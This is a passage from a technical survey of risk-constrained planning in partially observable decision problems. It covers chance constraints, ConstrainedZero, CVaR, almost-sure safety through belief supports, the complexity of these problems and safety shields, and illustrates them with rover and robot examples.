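where p is the probability of failing at this step and p′ is the estimated probability of failing later. RAO* uses a formula of the same form, but it first removes the unsafe states from the belief, so that p′ applies only to agents that are still safe. Moss and colleagues keep the full belief and assume that present and future failures are independent.

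Each half of the tunnel damages the rover with probability 0.1, so the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 for driving through both. The true risk is 0.15, because the same rocks threaten both halves and some rovers are damaged twice. The formula can also underestimate risk. If exactly one half contains a trap that is certain to cause damage, and the trap is equally likely to be in either half, the formula gives 0.75 instead of 1. In LightDark and in the aircraft problem below, a failure can occur only at the last step of a run, so the assumption causes no error.

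### A failure threshold that moves

A simple rule would allow only actions with F(b, a) at or below the target Δ₀. But if every action's estimate is above the target, the search has nothing left to choose from. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each belief in the tree its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at Δ₀ and changes whenever the search updates an estimate:

Δ(b) ← Δ(b) + η(1 − Δ₀) if F(b, a) > Δ(b)

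Δ(b) ← Δ(b) − ηΔ₀ otherwise

Here η is a step size. The search keeps the result between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions it has tried, so at least one action is always available. When it selects an action, it uses the larger of Δ(b) and Δ₀.

The effective threshold can thus rise above the target but never fall below it. If the target is 1% and the safest action tried so far has an estimated risk of 30%, the threshold rises to 30%. An agent that must act needs a rule for this situation, but the target then no longer caps the risk it can accept.

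The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès (2021) that keeps the error rate of a series of predictions near a chosen level. Adding up n updates shows what it guarantees. If an error is an estimate above the current threshold, then

share of errors − Δ₀ = (final threshold − initial threshold) / (ηn)

Both thresholds lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows. With the step size of 0.00001 that Moss and colleagues chose for its stability, it is guaranteed to be below 0.01 only after 10 million updates at a single belief. The equation does not hold whenever the search moves the threshold back inside the range of the estimates.

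Even with unlimited updates, the guarantee concerns how often estimates exceed the threshold during the search, not how often the agent fails. If the network predicts a risk of 0.5% for an action that really fails 5% of the time, the update cannot detect the mistake. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that planning with approximations may lead to deviations from the target. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* adds that the error from differences between simulated and real data is unknown, and that it is unclear how complex the network must be to eliminate error.

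### Results against the target

Moss and colleagues used three test problems. The target failure probability was 1% for LightDark and the aircraft problem, and 5% for the carbon storage problem. In the aircraft problem, the agent adjusts its climb rate to avoid an intruder and fails if their altitudes are within 50 metres of each other when they meet. Alerts and reversals of direction reduce the reward. In the carbon storage problem, any leak is a failure. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed, with the average reward in brackets.

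| Version | LightDark | Aircraft | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1% (13.07) | 0% (−0.74) | 5% (2.62) |
| Fixed threshold | 66% (27.47) | 3% (−1.00) | 69% (6.18) |
| Search without the network | 1% (1.86) | 32% (0.00) | 100% (6.87) |
| Network's suggested action, no search | 1% (12.88) | 0% (−0.86) | 6% (2.45) |
| Action with lowest predicted failure | 80% (0.05) | 0% (−1.62) | 0% (0.00) |

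A fixed threshold led to far more failures, although it sounds stricter. The selection formula may explain part of this. It multiplies an action's score by zero if the action is over the threshold, so when every action is over, all scores are equal and the search no longer prefers the safer ones. The fourth row shows that the network's suggested actions do nearly as well without any search, so most of the benefit ends up in the network.

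BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward, gave a worse trade-off between reward and safety than ConstrainedZero in LightDark at penalties from 10 to 1,000. It also needed a separate training run to find the failure rate that each penalty produced. ConstrainedZero still requires some tuning, because a larger η loosened the threshold faster and led to riskier behaviour with higher rewards.

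These results are better evidence that the method is useful than that it meets its risk targets. A policy with a 4.7% failure probability has about a 5% chance of failing at most once in 100 runs, so one failure in LightDark is weak evidence that the risk is 1%. In the aircraft problem, a policy with a 3% failure probability would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

### The number of runs that a rare failure requires

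Suppose a designer wants to show that a policy's risk is at most 0.1%. With n independent runs and no failures, the designer can be 95% confident if a policy with a risk of exactly 0.1% would pass the same test at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

This is the most favourable case. A policy with half the permitted risk would pass the test, which requires 2,995 runs without a failure, only 22% of the time. Measuring the risk takes many more runs. The standard error of a probability p estimated from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so reducing it to a tenth of p when p = 0.001 takes about 100,000 runs.

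A designer can do this once for a finished policy, but an online planner would have to do it for every action at every belief in its tree, often within a second. If the planner simulates an action with a 0.1% risk ten times, its risk estimate is zero in 99% of cases and at least 10% in the rest. Sampled beliefs have the same problem. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained* represents each belief by 500 sampled states in its experiments. If the true belief assigns 0.1% probability to unsafe states, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 samples is unsafe.

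Searching for the best action makes these errors worse, because the planner favours actions whose failures have not yet appeared in simulation. Suppose each of ten actions has a risk of 1%, the cap is 0.1%, and the planner simulates each action 100 times. Any one action shows no failures with probability 0.37, and at least one of the ten shows none with probability 0.99. The planner will therefore almost always find an action that seems to meet the cap, although the true risk of all ten is ten times the cap.

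The failure output of ConstrainedZero reduces this noise because it learns from all the training episodes that passed through similar beliefs. But it replaces sampling error with the network's own error, and failures are rare in the training episodes. If a policy meets a target of 0.1%, 10,000 episodes contain about ten failures, from which the network has to estimate the failure probability at all the beliefs that preceded them.

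### A floor for every belief

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, change what the constraint measures. A chance constraint averages over everything that could happen, so it mixes the agent's uncertainty about the current state with its uncertainty about future observations. Their probabilistic constraint has a separate threshold for each. A belief b is acceptable if

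P(safe | b) ≥ δ

and the policy must satisfy

P(every belief from now to step L is acceptable | π, b₀) ≥ 1 − ε

The floor δ limits how unsafe a belief may be. The tolerance ε is the highest allowed probability that future observations lead to an unacceptable belief.

Zhitnikov and Indelman give an example with three equally likely observations, after which the agent is safe with probability 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so a chance constraint that allows a 30% risk accepts the action. The probabilistic constraint with δ = 0.7 and ε = 0 rejects it, because the probability of safety after the first observation is only 0.1, which is below δ. The probabilistic constraint therefore addresses the objection that an average allows very unsafe behaviour after a bad observation.

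In the original tunnel problem, setting δ = 0.8 and ε = 0 lets the rover enter A after a "clear" reading, when A is safe with probability 0.8, but not after a "rocky" one. A tolerance above zero is harder to justify, because the constraint ignores how far a belief falls below the floor. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the rover may enter A after either reading, but not after both. Entering only after "clear" and entering only after "rocky" both earn 7, but the probability of damage is 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

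The constraint also depends on what the agent will observe later. Suppose the rover gets a perfect damage sensor. After entering A, it will know whether it has damaged a wheel, so its belief that it is safe becomes either 1 or 0. With ε = 0, the constraint no longer allows it to enter after a "clear" reading, although the sensor has not made the tunnel more dangerous. The designer would have to raise ε to 0.1 to permit the same driving as before.

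The relation to an ordinary chance constraint is simplest at two extremes. If the agent can always see its state, every belief is certain, δ has no effect, and ε is the cap on execution risk. If it never observes anything, each deterministic policy leads to a single sequence of beliefs, and the constraint caps the risk at each step at 1 − δ. Between these extremes, the union bound gives

execution risk ≤ ε + L(1 − δ)

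With δ = 0.99, ε = 0 and 20 steps, this allows a total risk of up to 20%. Zhitnikov and Indelman see it as an advantage that their constraint, unlike a chance constraint with a fixed cap, doesn't become harder to satisfy over longer horizons. But to keep the mission's total risk below a fixed level, a designer would have to raise the floor as the number of steps grew.

One experiment in the 2024 paper illustrates the size of this effect. A robot had to avoid obstacles while locating itself and mapping a landmark. With a floor of 0.8 and at most 20 steps, it collided in 40% of runs.

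### Pruning by belief

With continuous observations, the planner can check the constraint only on a sample of m observation sequences. Zhitnikov and Indelman save work by stopping as soon as the result is certain. With m = 100 and ε = 0.1, an action passes once 90 sequences have stayed above the floor, and it fails once 11 have not. The result is the same as checking all 100.

With ε = 0, a single unacceptable belief rules out an action. The planner can therefore prune actions as it descends the tree, and every remaining action satisfies the sampled constraint. RAO* needs a further check after pruning because its branches share one total risk.

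The 2024 version adds this pruning to a Monte Carlo tree search over beliefs with progressive widening. Whenever the search creates a belief below the floor, it deletes the action that led there and corrects the averages above it in the tree. Suppose it has tried a safe action 60 times with an average reward of 5 and another action 40 times with an average of 20, for a combined average of 11. If the second action proves dangerous, the search subtracts its 40 visits and its total reward of 800, leaving 60 visits and an average of 5. It makes the same correction at each earlier belief, so the averages there no longer include rewards from the deleted action.

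The search also checks the belief after the action but before the next observation. The probability of being safe at that point is the average over all possible observations, including those that the search has not sampled. In a simulated version of air hockey, a robot had to push a puck into a goal without either of them touching the edge area. The results for 20 runs at each setting show how much this extra check matters:

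| Floor δ | Checked before the observation | Safe runs | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | yes | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | no | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | no | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, the planner accepted only beliefs in which every sampled state was safe, yet four out of five runs were unsafe. With the same requirement and the extra check, every run was safe, but the puck never reached the goal.

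The planner may also discard the unsafe states from a belief before it simulates the next step, as RAO* does. In a field of tiny obstacles, a version that kept these states reached a belief from which it had pruned every action. It had pruned even standing still, because waiting can't undo a collision that may already have happened.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained* gives two guarantees, both for ε = 0. First, the tree contains only actions whose sampled beliefs all meet the floor, and unlike the budget guarantee of CC-POMCP, this holds whenever the search stops. Second, a variant of the algorithm converges in probability to the optimal value under the constraint, at an exponential rate. This theorem requires bounded rewards and an action sampler that has a positive probability of coming close to the best action. The noise in the robot's movements must also be bounded, or the search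 will eventually sample an unsafe outcome of every action.

The first guarantee covers only the observations in the tree. If an observation with a probability of 1% leads to an unsafe belief, a planner that samples 100 observations misses it 37% of the time. The experiments compared the pruned search with CPFT-DPW, which had a budget of zero unacceptable beliefs. In a version of LightDark with a cliff and a pit, and only 15 simulations per decision, CPFT-DPW fell in 16 of 70 runs and the pruned search in none. But CPFT-DPW collected more reward on average, −76 against −115, so the abstract's claim that the new method always finds better actions is too strong. The claim does hold for a robotic vacuum cleaner that had to cross a room. Neither method entered the forbidden area, but CPFT-DPW kept so far from it that it never reached the goal.

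### A limit on what a run accumulates

All the constraints so far treat safety as a property of states. Some harms depend on the total over a run, such as radiation exposure, wear or financial loss, and no single step need be unsafe. Chatterjee and colleagues put the probability limit on the accumulated discounted payoff. For a floor k and a permitted failure probability Δ, the policy must satisfy

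P( Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ k | π, b₀ ) ≥ 1 − Δ

and, among the policies that do, the planner looks for the one with the highest expected payoff. With Δ = 0, the floor has to hold in every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero. For a cost, the inequality inside the brackets is reversed, and k becomes a ceiling.

A planner can turn this into an ordinary chance constraint by including the payoff still needed in the hidden state. This amount starts at k and follows the same rule as the admissible cost, except that the planner subtracts the run's actual payoff at each step instead of an expected value. A run fails if it ends with some payoff still needed. An infinite run has no final step at which to check this, but discounting limits how much later steps can add. If each step's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, everything after step 90 adds at most 0.2 to the total. Stopping there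 can misclassify only runs that are less than 0.2 short of the floor.

If the agent can't observe its payoff, several totals are possible even for a single history. Suppose the rover has crossed tunnel A after a "clear" reading, so it has taken 10 units of damage with probability 0.2 and none otherwise. Its total damage must not exceed 12. If the next stretch is sure to add 2 units, the total will be 2 or 12, which is within the limit. If it is sure to add 3, the total will be 3 or 13, which violates the limit in a fifth of the runs that reach this point. The extra unit of damage raises the expected cost only from 4 to 5, but it raises the probability of a violation from 0 to 0.2.

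A floor can also encourage gambling. If a rover needs a total payoff of 10, has 3 and can make one more move, a certain gain of 5 leaves it below the floor, but a 30% chance of gaining 7 sometimes reaches it. The gamble therefore does better under the constraint, even though its expected gain is only 2.1. Once the rover cannot reach the floor, the constraint no longer affects its choices.

For a finite tree of histories, the planner can use a linear program like the one for execution risk with fractional variables, replacing the risk of a first violation with the chance that the payoff after a complete history is below the floor. Larger problems again need sampling. Moss and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Brázdil, Chatterjee and others for problems with visible states and a chance constraint. It combines tree search with learned estimates of value and risk, and uses a linear program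 to choose the action probabilities.

### Averaging over the worst runs

A cap on the probability of a large cost takes no account of how large the cost is once it exceeds the threshold. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does. At level α, it is the average cost in the worst fraction α of runs. Three cost distributions show how it differs from the other measures:

| Cost of a run | Average | Probability of a cost above 10 | Average of the worst 5% |
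|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 in 1% of runs, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 in 1% of runs, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1% | 200 |

Only the tail average separates all three. A limit c on the tail average also implies the chance constraint that at most a fraction α of runs cost more than c, because otherwise the worst fraction α would average more than c. If costs are never negative, the tail average is at most the ordinary average divided by α. An expected-cost budget of αc therefore guarantees the limit, though it is often stricter than necessary.

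A standard formula makes the tail average of the total cost X easier to plan with:

CVaR(X) = minimum over k of ( k + E[ max(X − k, 0) ] / α )

For a fixed k, requiring the bracket to be at most c is the same as setting an expected-cost budget of α(c − k) on the amount by which a run's accumulated cost exceeds k. A designer can add the accumulated cost to the hidden state, count the excess as a cost at the end of the run, and use an ordinary C-POMDP solver for a range of values of k. The best of the resulting policies solves the original problem, up to errors from the spacing of the k values and from the solver.

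Zhitnikov and Indelman instead apply CVaR within a single belief, to the distance between the robot's possible positions and the region free of a given obstacle. If 5% of the belief lies inside the obstacle, the probability of a collision is 5% whether the robot would be 1 centimetre or 1 metre inside. The average distance over the worst 5% is 1 centimetre in the first case and 1 metre in the second, so a limit on that average can allow a graze and forbid a crash. This constraint does not limit the tail of the cost over whole runs.

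Their definition can give too low a value in this application. It takes the expected distance given that the distance is at least its 1 − α quantile, which equals the average of the worst fraction α only if the distance has zero probability of being exactly at the quantile. But every safe position has a distance of exactly zero. If 4% of the belief lies 1 metre inside the obstacle and α is 5%, the quantile is zero, so the formula averages over the whole belief and gives 4 centimetres. The average of the worst 5% is 80 centimetres, which the minimisation formula also gives.

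Estimating a tail average takes even more simulation than estimating a probability of failure. Out of 1,000 simulated runs, only ten determine the average of the worst 1%. If one run in 10,000 has a cost of 100,000 and the rest cost nothing, the true average of the worst 1% is 1,000, but about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 runs give an estimate of zero.

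## Almost-sure safety and the set of safe beliefs

To rule out violations entirely, a planner only needs to know which hidden states are possible and where each action could lead from them, so it doesn't have to estimate small probabilities. It can replace the infinite set of beliefs with a finite set of supports, where a belief's support is the set of states to which it gives nonzero probability. The number of supports can still be very large.

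### Why only the support matters

If a policy can lead the agent into an unsafe state, some finite path leads there. The probability of that path is the product of the initial probability of its first state and the probabilities of every action, transition and observation along the way, so it is zero only if one of these factors is zero. Lowering the initial probability of the first state from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the path less likely but not impossible. A policy that is safe from one belief is therefore safe from every belief with the same support.

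The agent can also update the support without knowing any probabilities. After action a and observation o, support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(s′, a, o) > 0 }

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) point out in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that this update needs only the POMDP's graph of possible transitions and observations.

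A model with |S| hidden states has at most 2^|S| − 1 supports, one for each non-empty set of states. That is 1,023 for 10 states and about 137 billion for 37. The actual number is usually smaller, because states that the agent can tell apart never share a support. One 37-state grid problem in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* has about 1.1 billion supports.

### When probability zero means impossible

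An event with probability zero can still be possible, such as a fair coin coming up heads forever. The difference between probability zero and impossibility disappears when the agent only has to avoid unsafe states. A run that enters an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, and in a finite model every possible path of finite length has positive probability. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore treat almost-sure safety and certain safety as the same requirement. They add that the same starting points would be safe if an opponent, rather than chance, picked the outcome of every action.

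Reaching a goal is different, because only an infinite run can fail to reach it. Suppose a rover has to climb a slope, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns the rover to the bottom. Ten failures in a row have probability one in ten billion, and failing forever has probability zero, so a rover that keeps trying almost surely reaches the top. But an endless series of failures is still possible, and an opponent who picked the outcomes would choose it. If a planner must guarantee that every possible run reaches the top, it has to reject this policy.

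### Computing a winning region by hand

For a requirement to avoid unsafe states, the largest winning region contains every support from which some policy is safe forever. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) computes it by repeated deletion:

1. Start with all supports that contain no unsafe state.
2. Delete every support that has no action whose possible successors are all still in the set.
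3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to delete.

Suppose exactly one of two tunnels is rocky. The rover starts on a plateau, where it can either survey the tunnels to learn for certain which one is rocky, or drive down to a ledge. From the ledge it can only slide to the cave floor, where it has to enter one of the tunnels. The clear tunnel leads to an exit where the rover can stay, and the rocky one damages it. The rover always knows where it is, so on the plateau, the ledge and the floor, its support can be "rocks on the left", "rocks on the right" or "either". The exit adds one more, for a total of ten safe supports.

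| Place | Rocks on the left | Rocks on the right | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | stays | stays | stays, if the rover surveys |
| Ledge | stays | stays | deleted in round 2 |
| Floor | stays | stays | deleted in round 1 |

Round 1 deletes the support in which the rover is on the floor and doesn't know where the rocks are, because either tunnel may damage it. Round 2 deletes the support in which the rover is on the ledge and doesn't know where the rocks are, because it can only slide into the support deleted in round 1. In round 3, the plateau stays because, although driving to the ledge without a survey leads to a deleted support, surveying leads to one of the two supports in which the rover knows where the rocks are. The procedure then stops with eight winning supports, including the exit.

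Every remaining support has an action that keeps the rover inside the set, so the rover can stay there forever. From a deleted support, every action has a positive probability of leading to an unsafe state or to a support deleted earlier, so no policy is safe.

Under almost-sure safety, randomizing can't make a risky action acceptable, as it can under a budget or a risk cap. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves the corresponding result for goals, which is that a policy no longer reaches the goal almost surely if it gives any positive probability to an action that may leave the region.

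In the floor example, the supports "rocks on the left" and "rocks on the right" are both winning, but their union is not, because the two cases need different actions. Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because removing a possible state never adds a possible successor. A program therefore needs to store only the winning supports that are not contained in a larger winning support.

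A losing support can still have winning subsets, and *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* uses these subsets to connect almost-sure guarantees with probabilities. If the rover is on the floor and its belief assigns probability 0.9 to the rocks being on the left, it can act as if that were certain and take the right-hand tunnel, which is safe with probability 0.9.

### Adding a goal

If the survey is right only 80% of the time, the deletion procedure still keeps "either" on the plateau, because the rover can stay safe by surveying forever, though it would then never reach the exit.

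*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* therefore distinguishes two properties of a region. In a deadlock-free region, every support has an action that cannot lead out of the region. In a productive region, every support also has a path to the goal along which no action can lead out. This is enough to reach the goal almost surely, because if chance takes the rover off the path, it stays in the region and can try again, so the probability of never succeeding shrinks to zero. With a perfect survey, all eight supports in the example form a productive region. With the 80% survey, a planner that requires the rover to reach the exit has to delete "either" on the plateau as well, which leaves seven.

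### Searching for simple policies with a SAT solver

Deletion becomes impractical when there are too many supports to list. The faster method in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* instead searches for simple policies with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of constraints. It builds on a 2016 method by Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies for finding a memoryless policy, one whose action depends only on the current observation. The main variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation and which hidden states it can reach. The constraints require that

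- the policy has at least one action for every observation;
- if it can reach a state and may take an action there, it can reach every possible successor;
- it cannot reach an unsafe state;
- from every state that it can reach, some permitted action may lead one step closer to the goal.

These constraints refer to hidden states instead of supports, so the solver never has to list the supports. If it finds a solution, the reachable states that share an observation form a winning support.

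Many problems have no memoryless winning policy. In one maze with 11 cells, the goal is cell 10, and cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same. An agent that may be in cell 6 or 8 has to go north first, but later it has to go south through cell 7. The incremental method solves such problems by reusing the policies it has already found:

1. The solver finds a policy that wins from some support outside the current region.
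2. The program adds all the supports from which this policy wins.
3. Later policies may switch to any policy found earlier, either immediately or after one more action.
4. The program repeats these steps until the solver finds nothing new.

In the maze, a memoryless policy wins from cells 1 and 5. Once the program can reuse this policy, the solver also finds one that wins from cells 6 and 8.

Each version of the region contains only winning supports, so a designer can stop the program early and still rely on the result. Stopping deletion early may leave losing supports in the set. However, the incremental method may miss winning supports that need more complicated policies. Giving the policies enough extra memory makes the method complete, but much slower.

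### The symbolic method and the run times

The symbolic method works on the supports themselves without listing them one by one. It describes each support by one bit per hidden state and stores sets of supports in a decision diagram, a compressed table that stores repeated parts only once. It keeps the model compact by splitting each step into two parts, first choosing an observation that could follow the action and then updating all the bits to match. Storm, a standard verification program, computes the largest winning region.

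The paper compares the methods on grid problems, using one core of a laptop with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. In Rocks, a robot has to collect a valuable rock without picking up a dangerous one. In Refuel, it has to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In Evade, it has to escape a faster agent. In Avoid, it has to keep away from patrols, and in Intercept, it has to catch another agent before that agent leaves. In Obstacle, it has to get past traps without knowing its exact position.

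| Problem and grid size | Hidden states | Supports | Winning supports found | Incremental method | Symbolic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 4 × 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | 400 s |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | out of time |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Evade, 7 × 7 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 s | out of time |
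| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | out of time |
| Intercept, 7 × 7 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 s | out of time |
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 s | out of memory |

These times are for running the incremental method until it finds nothing new. A designer who only needs a policy for the starting position can often stop much sooner, after 40 seconds instead of 745 in the Avoid problem. In the Evade problem, the 2016 method was faster, taking 270 seconds, while the incremental method took 576 to find a policy for the starting position. But the 2016 method needed settings chosen by hand for each problem, and no settings worked in the larger Rocks problem.

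The paper reports that the incremental method found the largest winning region in its benchmarks. This evidence is limited because the symbolic method, which guarantees the largest region, finished within the limits on only 3 of the 12 problem instances.

Carr and colleagues scale to larger problems by splitting them into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and computing a region for each part. They report handling environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could.

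### How hard the problem is

The deletion procedure takes time proportional to the size of the graph of supports, which can be exponential in the number of hidden states. No method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable in exponential time, and they have no polynomial-time algorithm. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) collects the known results for hidden states, and Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger cover visible states as well.

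| Requirement over an infinite run | Hidden states | Visible states |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time |
| Reach a goal with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time |
| Stay safe with some positive probability | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time |
| Stay safe with probability at least λ, where 0 < λ < 1 | undecidable | polynomial time |

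Over an infinite run with hidden states, it is easier to check whether zero risk is achievable than whether the risk can be kept to at most 1%, because no algorithm always answers the second question correctly. The planners for chance constraints avoid this problem by fixing a finite horizon or by approximating.

Winning policies can need an enormous amount of memory. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger construct a problem in which the agent is on one of several hidden loops whose lengths are different prime numbers. One action is safe only at the end of a loop, so the agent has to count steps and use it when every loop would be at its end. With ten loops, the problem has only 129 cells, but the agent has to count to about 6.5 billion. At each earlier step it has a 50% chance of going back to a visible start, so it is extremely unlikely to count that far, but a zero-risk policy must still cover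 that case.

Supports alone can give the wrong answer to the third question in the table. Suppose a rover's axle may be cracked, the rover can't detect cracks, and a cracked axle eventually breaks. There is a positive probability that the axle is sound, in which case the rover stays safe forever. But in the graph of supports, "cracked or sound" can lead to "broken" at every step, so treating this graph as an ordinary MDP gives the incorrect result that the axle will break with probability 1. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger give an example of this form. They instead find the individual states from which almost-sure safety is possible, then check whether the agent can reach one of them with positive probability without a violation.

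A policy can also need more information than the belief's support to meet a requirement with probability 1. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol consider an agent that may enter bad states at first but must eventually stop entering them. In their example, the support never changes after the first step. Alternating between two actions meets the requirement almost surely, but any policy that depends only on the support keeps returning to the bad states forever.

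### The price of a noisy sensor

In the original tunnel problem, ten independent "clear" readings from the 80% sensor reduce the odds of rocks to 1 to 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. Entering tunnel A would then have an expected cost of 0.00001, and a risk cap of one in a million would allow it. But almost-sure safety still forbids entering the tunnel, because rocks remain in the belief's support.

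The type of sensor error matters more than its frequency. Suppose a different sensor never reports "clear" when there are rocks, but raises a false alarm half the time when there are none. If rocks are as likely as not, it is right only 75% of the time, yet a single "clear" reading removes rocks from the support. If the tunnel is clear and the rover can repeat the reading, it will almost surely get a "clear" eventually. A designer who needs zero risk should therefore look for a sensor that never misses the hazard, even if it often raises false alarms.

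Learned perception rarely has this property. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested a safety filter based on supports in several simulated problems. In one of them, TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line while taxiing. The camera's neural network confuses so many positions that the winning region was empty, and the filter blocked almost every run from the first step. In a grid problem with 50 states and only three observations, 98–99% of runs got stuck because the filter blocked every action. But in the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, where the observations almost identify the state, 97–99% of runs finished safely and none got stuck.

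Scarbro and Mangal explain that a support treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001. Methods that keep the probabilities can permit more actions, but they accept risk. On TaxiNet, 53% of runs with Scarbro and Mangal's most cautious probability-based filter finished safely, 25.5% failed, and the rest got stuck.

### A payoff that every run must reach

Supports can also be used to guarantee a minimum total payoff. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* maximises the expected discounted payoff over policies whose payoff is at least a threshold t in every run. Here too, "every run" and "with probability 1" are equivalent, because discounting ensures that a run with a total payoff below t can no longer reach t after some finite number of steps.

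The paper's example is a mining robot with a discount factor of 0.5. The ore is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 otherwise, and mining it is worth 100. Each type has its own mining mode, which always succeeds on that type and causes catastrophic failure on the other. A safe mode works on either type with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. The robot can also spend a step using a sensor that always identifies the ore correctly.

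| Threshold t | Best policy | Expected payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mine as type 1 immediately | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | Try safe mode up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| 10 | Try safe mode once, then use the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| 25 | Use the sensor immediately | 25 | 25 |

To enforce the threshold, the planner keeps track of the payoff R still required, as it would for a chance constraint on accumulated payoff. An action is allowed only if, whatever the agent observes next, the immediate payoff plus γ times the payoff the agent can guarantee afterwards is at least R. With t = 5, R starts at 5, and the discount doubles it after each failed attempt in safe mode, to 10 and then to 20. If safe mode fails, the robot can still use the sensor, which guarantees a payoff of 25 from the next step, worth 12.5 now. Safe mode is therefore allowed when R is 5 or 10, but not when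 it is 20. The robot's belief about the ore is the same throughout, so its policy must depend on R as well as on the belief.

The payoff that the agent can guarantee from support B depends on no probabilities:

f(B) = max over a of min over o of [ r(B, a) + γ f(B′) ]

where r(B, a) is the immediate payoff and B′ is the support after action a and observation o. The planner computes f before the mission by starting from zero and applying the formula repeatedly. If payoffs are never negative, it can stop early and still use the result, because the values never exceed the true guarantee.

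During the mission, an adapted version of POMCP searches the allowed actions for the one with the highest expected payoff. It updates the support separately from its particles, so the threshold holds even if the particles miss a possible state. Exact guarantees require that the agent can observe its payoffs. If it can't, computing f is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in automata theory, although a planner can still use a lower bound.

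In a version of Rocksample with 10,207 states, the preparation took 184 seconds and each decision about 0.8 seconds. The average payoff was about 15.7 for thresholds up to 6 and fell to 11.3 for thresholds above 6.5. In a corridor where traps spin the robot around, raising the threshold from 0 to 5,150 lowered the average payoff by 14%, from about 7,137 to 6,161.

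## Enforcing almost-sure safety with shields

A winning region determines which actions are safe, but safe actions may earn very different rewards. A shield is a filter, built from the region, that removes the unsafe actions at every step. A separate program, such as a tree search or a learning agent, then chooses among the remaining actions to maximise reward and needs no safety constraint of its own.

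### How the filter works

The designer computes a winning region before the mission. Each step of the mission then works as follows:

1. The shield updates the belief support from the last action and observation.
2. For each action, it lists the supports that could come next, one for each possible observation.
3. It allows the action only if all of these supports are in the winning region.
4. The agent chooses among the allowed actions.

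For example, while the rover on the plateau doesn't know which tunnel is rocky, the shield lets it survey the tunnels but not drive down to the ledge. After the survey, the shield allows both actions, and the agent decides when to drive down. On the cave floor, the shield allows only the clear tunnel.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields with agents that learn by trial and error. These agents normally have to cause accidents before they learn to avoid them. With a shield, every policy that picks only allowed actions is safe, so the guarantee holds even for an untrained agent that picks among those actions at random.

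### What the shield has to know

Updating the support doesn't require probabilities, so the designer only has to know which transitions and observations are possible. Carr and colleagues prove that if the designer's model has exactly the same transitions as the real system but the wrong probabilities, the shield is valid both for avoiding unsafe states and for reaching a goal.

If the model includes every real transition and some that never happen, the shield still prevents the agent from reaching unsafe states. The support it tracks contains every state that is really possible and perhaps a few more, and an action that is safe for the larger set is also safe for the smaller one. But the shield no longer guarantees that the agent will reach the goal. If the model includes a path out of a side chamber and that path has collapsed, the shield may let the rover into the chamber, where it will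 be safe but unable to get out.

The dangerous mistake is to leave a real possibility out of the model. Suppose the designer models the survey as perfect, but it is wrong one time in a million. After a wrong result, the belief support contains only the wrong state, and the shield allows the rover to enter only the rocky tunnel.

### What shielded agents learned

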